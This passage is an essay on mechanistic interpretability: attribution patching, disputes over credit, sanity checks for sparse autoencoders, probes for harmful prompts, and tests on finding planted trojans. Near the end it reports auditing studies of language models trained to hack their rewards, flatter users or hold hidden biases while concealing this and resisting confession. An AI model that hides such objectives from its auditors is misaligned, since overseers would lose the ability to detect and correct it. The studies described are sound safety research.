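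In their 2025 circuit-tracing papers, Anthropic researchers drew graphs of the steps behind a model's answer and tested them by perturbing the model. They continued to be candid about their methods' limits, reporting that this one gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Attribution patching and the return of the gradient

Activation patching is slow because every patch requires another run of the model. Nanda worked on a shortcut at Anthropic in early 2022, after Olah suggested looking at approximations based on gradients. The result, attribution patching, estimates the effect of a patch as

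change in m ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient of m

with the gradient taken on the corrupted run. For an activation made of many numbers, the products are added up. Two forward runs and one backward pass through the model give estimates for every activation at once. For GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small, and a prompt of 100 tokens, *Attribution Patching* put the speed-up for patching every head at every position at roughly 30,000 times, while admitting that the comparison was somewhat unfair to smarter ways of patching.

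Attribution patching is nearly the same calculation as gradient-times-input, a saliency method, but it uses internal activations and multiplies the gradient by the difference between two runs instead of by the input. It does better than a saliency map on the two-input function. The gradient at the corrupted input (0, 0) is 1 and the difference in x₁ is 1, so it correctly predicts a change of 1. But it can fail wherever the corrupted run falls on a flat part of the function, for the same reason that saliency maps fail under saturation. Suppose the patch that raised m by 4.5 changed a single activation by 2, and the gradient there had flattened to 0.1. Attribution patching would predict a change of 0.2 rather than 4.5, and the activation would look unimportant.

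In Nanda's tests on the John and Mary task, the estimates were good for attention head outputs and most layers, but bad for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. Nanda presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses for stricter tests, and wrote that missing an important component is therefore much worse than flagging an unimportant one, because researchers can catch a false alarm with a real patch but won't test a component they have already ruled out.

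Attribution patching tends to produce false negatives. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), a Google DeepMind team that included Nanda, identified two classes of failure that cause them. They changed the method to reduce these errors and added a way to bound the probability that some remain. Even without these changes, the method beat the other fast approximations they tested, and they recommend it as a filter before real patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, likewise found that a simple version did better than existing automated methods for finding circuits.

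Mechanistic interpretability, a name chosen to set the field apart from saliency maps, thus came to rely on the same arithmetic as those maps. Olah's own team had already multiplied activations by gradients in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in 2018, and Nanda cites that article as a precursor. Attribution patching improved on saliency maps by defining more clearly what its scores estimate. Researchers disagreed about what a saliency score should measure, so they also disagreed about which tests were fair. An attribution patching score predicts the result of one specific experiment, which anyone who doubts the score can run.

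### Who used interventions first

Nanda's glossary credited activation patching to the ROME paper, a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues of how a language model stores facts. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Vig's team studied gender bias, such as when a model continues "The nurse washed" with "her" but "The doctor washed" with "his". They swapped the activations of individual heads and layers between such prompts to see which ones carried the bias. They adapted the idea from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for finding the intermediate steps through which a cause has its effect. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, still introduces patching as an application of causal mediation analysis.

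Nanda had changed the credit before Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote their critique. *Attribution Patching* names the study by Vig's team as the earliest work of this kind that Nanda had seen, and Zhang and Nanda also cite that study. The earlier omission looks like unfamiliarity with the older literature, which is Saphra and Wiegreffe's more general complaint.

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities. Language researchers had been analysing the insides of neural networks since about 2016, and in 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP, a workshop devoted to the subject. They had already argued about correlation and causation. Some early probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and in many studies of single neurons, researchers used interventions to check their findings. The circuits researchers came from computer vision, where their approach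 was a real departure from earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that when the circuits researchers switched to language models in 2021, their goals and methods continued what others in that field were already doing.

The newcomers mostly published on blogs and forums, while established researchers published at NLP conferences, so each group could easily overlook the other. Several NLP researchers complained on social media that mechanistic papers reinvented known tools. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, objected that one 2023 paper ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Such posts are stronger evidence that people were annoyed than that any particular result was old, but the history of patching supports the complaint in at least one case.

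Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers. Earlier researchers had described individual attention heads with predictable behaviour, and the work on induction heads went further by explaining how two heads work together. Mechanistic researchers more often back up the attention patterns they display with causal tests. They also brought energy, money and students to a subject that had struggled to attract an audience.

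### What "mechanistic" came to mean

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word:

- the narrow technical use, for research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network;
- the broad technical use, for any research on a network's internals;
- the narrow cultural use, for work by people from the mechanistic interpretability community;
- the broad cultural use, for all interpretability research, especially on language models.

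The 2020 study of gender bias meets both technical definitions of "mechanistic" but not the narrow cultural one. A probe with no causal test meets only the broad technical definition. Some researchers want an even stricter standard that requires a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude most early mechanistic work. Induction heads, for example, would fail it because they are only one step in the path.

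The glossary shows how hard it was to separate mechanistic from non-mechanistic work by method. Nanda classified activation patching as mechanistic but the ROME editing technique, whose inventors used patching to develop it, as non-mechanistic. He distinguished the field as a whole more by its community than by its methods, writing that it mostly "feels distinct" in its culture, its research taste and the kinds of evidence people care about.

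The argument continued on AI safety forums in 2025 and 2026. One critic asked why accounts of the field's history left out explainable AI research by people outside the community. The critic also questioned Olah's choice of a name meant to separate the field from the weaknesses of earlier methods, when mechanistic methods kept showing the same weaknesses. The subspace illusion gives the second criticism some support, although mechanistic researchers found and published that problem themselves.

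Others noticed that by 2026 many people had come to use "mechanistic interpretability" for any technique that uses a model's weights or activations to understand or predict its behaviour, and called the original reverse-engineering project "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. One participant thought it perverse to apply the term to linear probes, which need not reveal any mechanism. Another replied that people do use it that way, and pointed to the posters at that year's mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

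## Whether mechanistic methods pass the tests that saliency maps failed

In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed over 300 works on what they called inner interpretability, meaning any method that explains a network's internal parts. They treated mechanistic interpretability as one ambitious goal within this group. They argued that interpretability research was "largely unproductive" and called for tougher tests. Other researchers have since run such tests, some modelled on the ones that saliency maps failed.

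### Inner methods and how to judge them

Räuker and colleagues sorted methods by the part of the network they explain:

- weights, for example by learning which weights a task needs;
- single neurons, for example by visualising them or switching them off;
- subnetworks, which include circuits;
- representations, the pattern of activations across a whole layer, which researchers study with probes among other tools.

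Räuker and colleagues grouped circuits and probes together as inner methods. They left out saliency maps, which explain inputs, but wrote that this does not make input attribution less valuable for safety. They focused on inner methods because interest in them was high and because these methods suit certain jobs, such as editing a network by hand or detecting knowledge that a model does not reveal. They included gradient attribution when researchers apply it to hidden neurons, but warned that it is only as valid as the local linear approximation behind it.

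Räuker and colleagues mainly criticized researchers in the field for mistaking hypotheses for conclusions. They also complained that researchers tend to cherry-pick neurons and circuits that are easy to explain, and wanted them to explain randomly chosen ones as well. Many successes of circuits research had come from toy models and had taken experts a great deal of work.

Researchers ranked the kinds of evidence that an interpretability method works. The weakest is that an explanation looks right, as when someone sees a neuron's visualisation and decides that the neuron detects dogs. Testing a prediction gives better evidence, for example by checking whether the neuron fires more for photographs with dogs than for those without. The best evidence is that the method helps people do something useful with a model. One way to test this is to hide a flaw in a network and see whether the method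 helps someone find it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most of the recent tests concern sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to separate the features that polysemantic neurons mix together. Ideally, a sparse autoencoder learns one direction for each feature, and it can learn more directions than the layer has neurons. It rewrites a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

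where b is a constant, the d's are learned directions, and the z's say how strongly each direction is present. Researchers call each direction, together with its z, a latent. An encoder computes the z's from x, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises using many latents at once. (Newer designs often limit the number of active latents directly.)

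Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can write the activations as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Both are exact, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the second. If the network was using two separate features, the autoencoder has merged them, and researchers can't detect this from the reconstruction because it is still exact.

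Real dictionaries are too large to check by hand, so researchers automate the work. One language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description, such as "legal terms". A second model uses the description to predict which other passages will activate the latent. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's auto-interpretability score.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

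Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) based the test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* on Adebayo and colleagues' weight randomisation. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they also replaced each word's input to a trained model with fresh noise, so that a repeated word had a different input each time. They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder.

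In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. But random copies of the smallest model scored relatively low, which fits an earlier finding that these scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

A likely reason is that language is already sparse, since any particular word is usually absent, and a random network may preserve much of this structure. A latent that fires only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each latent's activity spread across different words. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those layers hold more abstract features. In random models it tended to be lower and did not grow with depth.

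The test is nearly the same as the one for saliency maps, but the failure is different. Guided backpropagation produced the same picture for a trained and a random network, whereas the autoencoders found different features in the two, and the average score did not reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models. But their result means that a high score, which people had been using as evidence of learned computation, is poor evidence of it.

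In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version they fixed the directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder weights at random values. In a third, they let the directions change during training but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. If the usual measures detect meaningful features, a fully trained autoencoder should score much higher than these three versions.

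The third version nearly matched full training on interpretability, scoring 0.87 against 0.90. It also did as well on a causal test, which edits latents to change one fact but not others, for example so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French. However, this version had room to learn, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length somewhere new. The versions with fully fixed parts did worse. They explained 58% and 60% of the variance in the activations, against 85% for full training, and scored around 0.6 on the causal test, against about 0.73. Fully random directions matched full training only at recognising a concept from a single latent, where both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match any concept by chance.

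Their experiment on artificial data is harder to explain away. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on those activations. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. They present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

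In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked the standard benchmark suite and found that two of its measures should not be used. At some settings, both gave autoencoders worse scores the longer they were trained. Different measures broadly agreed on how to rank very different autoencoders, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but hardly agreed on similar ones (0.08). Two versions of one test that differ only in how many latents they use tended to rank similar autoencoders in opposite orders. Saliency maps have almost the same problem, because the choice of faithfulness measure can reverse the ranking of two explanations. Chanin did find one fairly reliable measure, which averages over 113 datasets, whereas an older version used five.

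### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

A method can describe a network correctly and still be of little use. In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect users who ask a chatbot for something harmful. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, which doesn't need a learned dictionary of features.

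They expected autoencoders to do well on unfamiliar prompts because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity than a full probe to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. They trained both probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for a dangerous sentence to be repeated in capitals.

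On the new prompts, the linear probe had an AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, of over 0.999. No single latent fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents fit it well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

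The autoencoders did help the team find flaws in the training data. One of the latents that best separated the two kinds of training prompt responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this and similar flaws before the comparison, which helped the linear probe too. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also reveal such flaws.

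Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who has used sparse autoencoders to study models, objected that the experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalise better, because people's concept of harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts. Marks thought a fairer test would let people read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. Nanda, a co-author of the Google DeepMind report, replied that a large gap still suggested that the autoencoders had missed the right concepts, and that the autoencoders' few successes elsewhere seemed niche or contrived.

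I find Marks's objection convincing as a defence of autoencoders' explanations of a model, but not of the claim that autoencoders are useful for this task. The result only resembles the failures of saliency maps, since losing to a probe does not show that an explanation is false. It still complicates the contrast with earlier work, because language researchers were already using such probes in 2018. However, a probe used only to classify prompts does not explain how the model works, and Marks would not count it as interpretability at all.

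### Finding planted flaws

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the kind of test that Räuker and colleagues, including Casper, had proposed. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a wrong answer whenever some trigger appears. For example, a small smiley face made the classifier label an image "bullfrog", and a fork made it label an image "cicada". Other triggers changed the style of the whole image.

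Researchers tested 16 attribution methods, including saliency maps, on images that already contained a small pasted-in trigger, so the methods only had to highlight it. Even with this advantage, most struggled to do better than an edge detector, the same comparison that had led Adebayo and colleagues to design their tests.

Casper and colleagues then tested nine methods that generate images from scratch, without needing an example of the trigger. They showed the images to 1,000 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. On average, no method led people to the right answer more than half the time, and none worked in general for style triggers. Some of the best methods came from research on fooling networks.

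In one test that bears directly on circuits research, the team visualised the ten neurons just before the output that most increased the score for the trojan's wrong answer. This helped people less than visualising the output neuron for that answer. The team suspected that networks recognise a trigger through patterns across many neurons, and that looking at several neurons reveals distracting features. The visualisations failed at the same task as the saliency maps, though by a different measure. The test also covered only visualisations, since nobody traced the weights between neurons as Cammarata and colleagues did for curves. Because networks learn trojans unusually strongly, real bugs may be harder to find.

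In 2025, Anthropic researchers including Marks ran a similar test with people and a language model. They trained the model to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. Although this looked like a success for sparse autoencoders, Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, had been a good baseline for the task, and concluded that the training data had been easier to understand without interpretability than expected.

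An experiment with four teams cannot compare many tools, and people who know the answer cannot repeat it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or flattering the user. They instilled each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

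The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many pieces of raw text for the target to continue, outside the usual chat format. This tool did not use the target's internals. Tools that did raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of model.

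There were exceptions. On one model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 run of 16 without an autoencoder and 8 of 16 with one, although other tools did better still. In another case, the autoencoder pointed to features about competitive programming, which were closely related to the hidden behaviour of cheating on coding tests, but the agent never asked the right questions. The autoencoder had still provided relevant evidence, whereas the saliency maps in Casper and colleagues' test often failed to highlight the trigger. A more capable agent might make better use of such evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of supporting software to matter less as agents improve. These narrowly trained models may also be easier to inspect than models whose bad behaviour arises naturally, in which case internal tools might do even worse in practice.

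### What proponents now claim

Proponents have acknowledged many of these problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes what the field has yet to solve, including problems with its basic methods and foundations. Its authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and elsewhere, and included both Nanda and Casper. Smith and colleagues referred readers to the paper's list of flaws in sparse autoencoders.

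Smith and colleagues shifted their own work away from autoencoders. They thought autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had put too much effort into them, but they expected to keep them as one tool among several. Marks accepted that anyone hoping for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should be disappointed. Marks had hoped only for a way to group activations that is loosely tied to how the model works, and argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, even a vague version of it should be useful already.

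Nanda, who in 2022 still ranked reverse engineering the weights above all other evidence, has changed position the most. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the Google DeepMind team's shift from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that matter for safety, with progress measured on concrete tasks. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and trying more complex ones only when those fail. The team's agenda also deliberately includes much work that is not mechanistic. The team now chooses methods by whether they work and not by whether they reveal an algorithm, which gives up much of the original contrast with earlier explainable AI.

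Other researchers still want full reverse engineering. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that this goal is not dead and points to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful. It also argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out why a model misbehaves. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford web page, adds that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists have not given up on living things. Researchers can measure and alter every part of a network, which no biologist can do with an animal, but this does not guarantee that the network has an explanation short enough for a person to follow.
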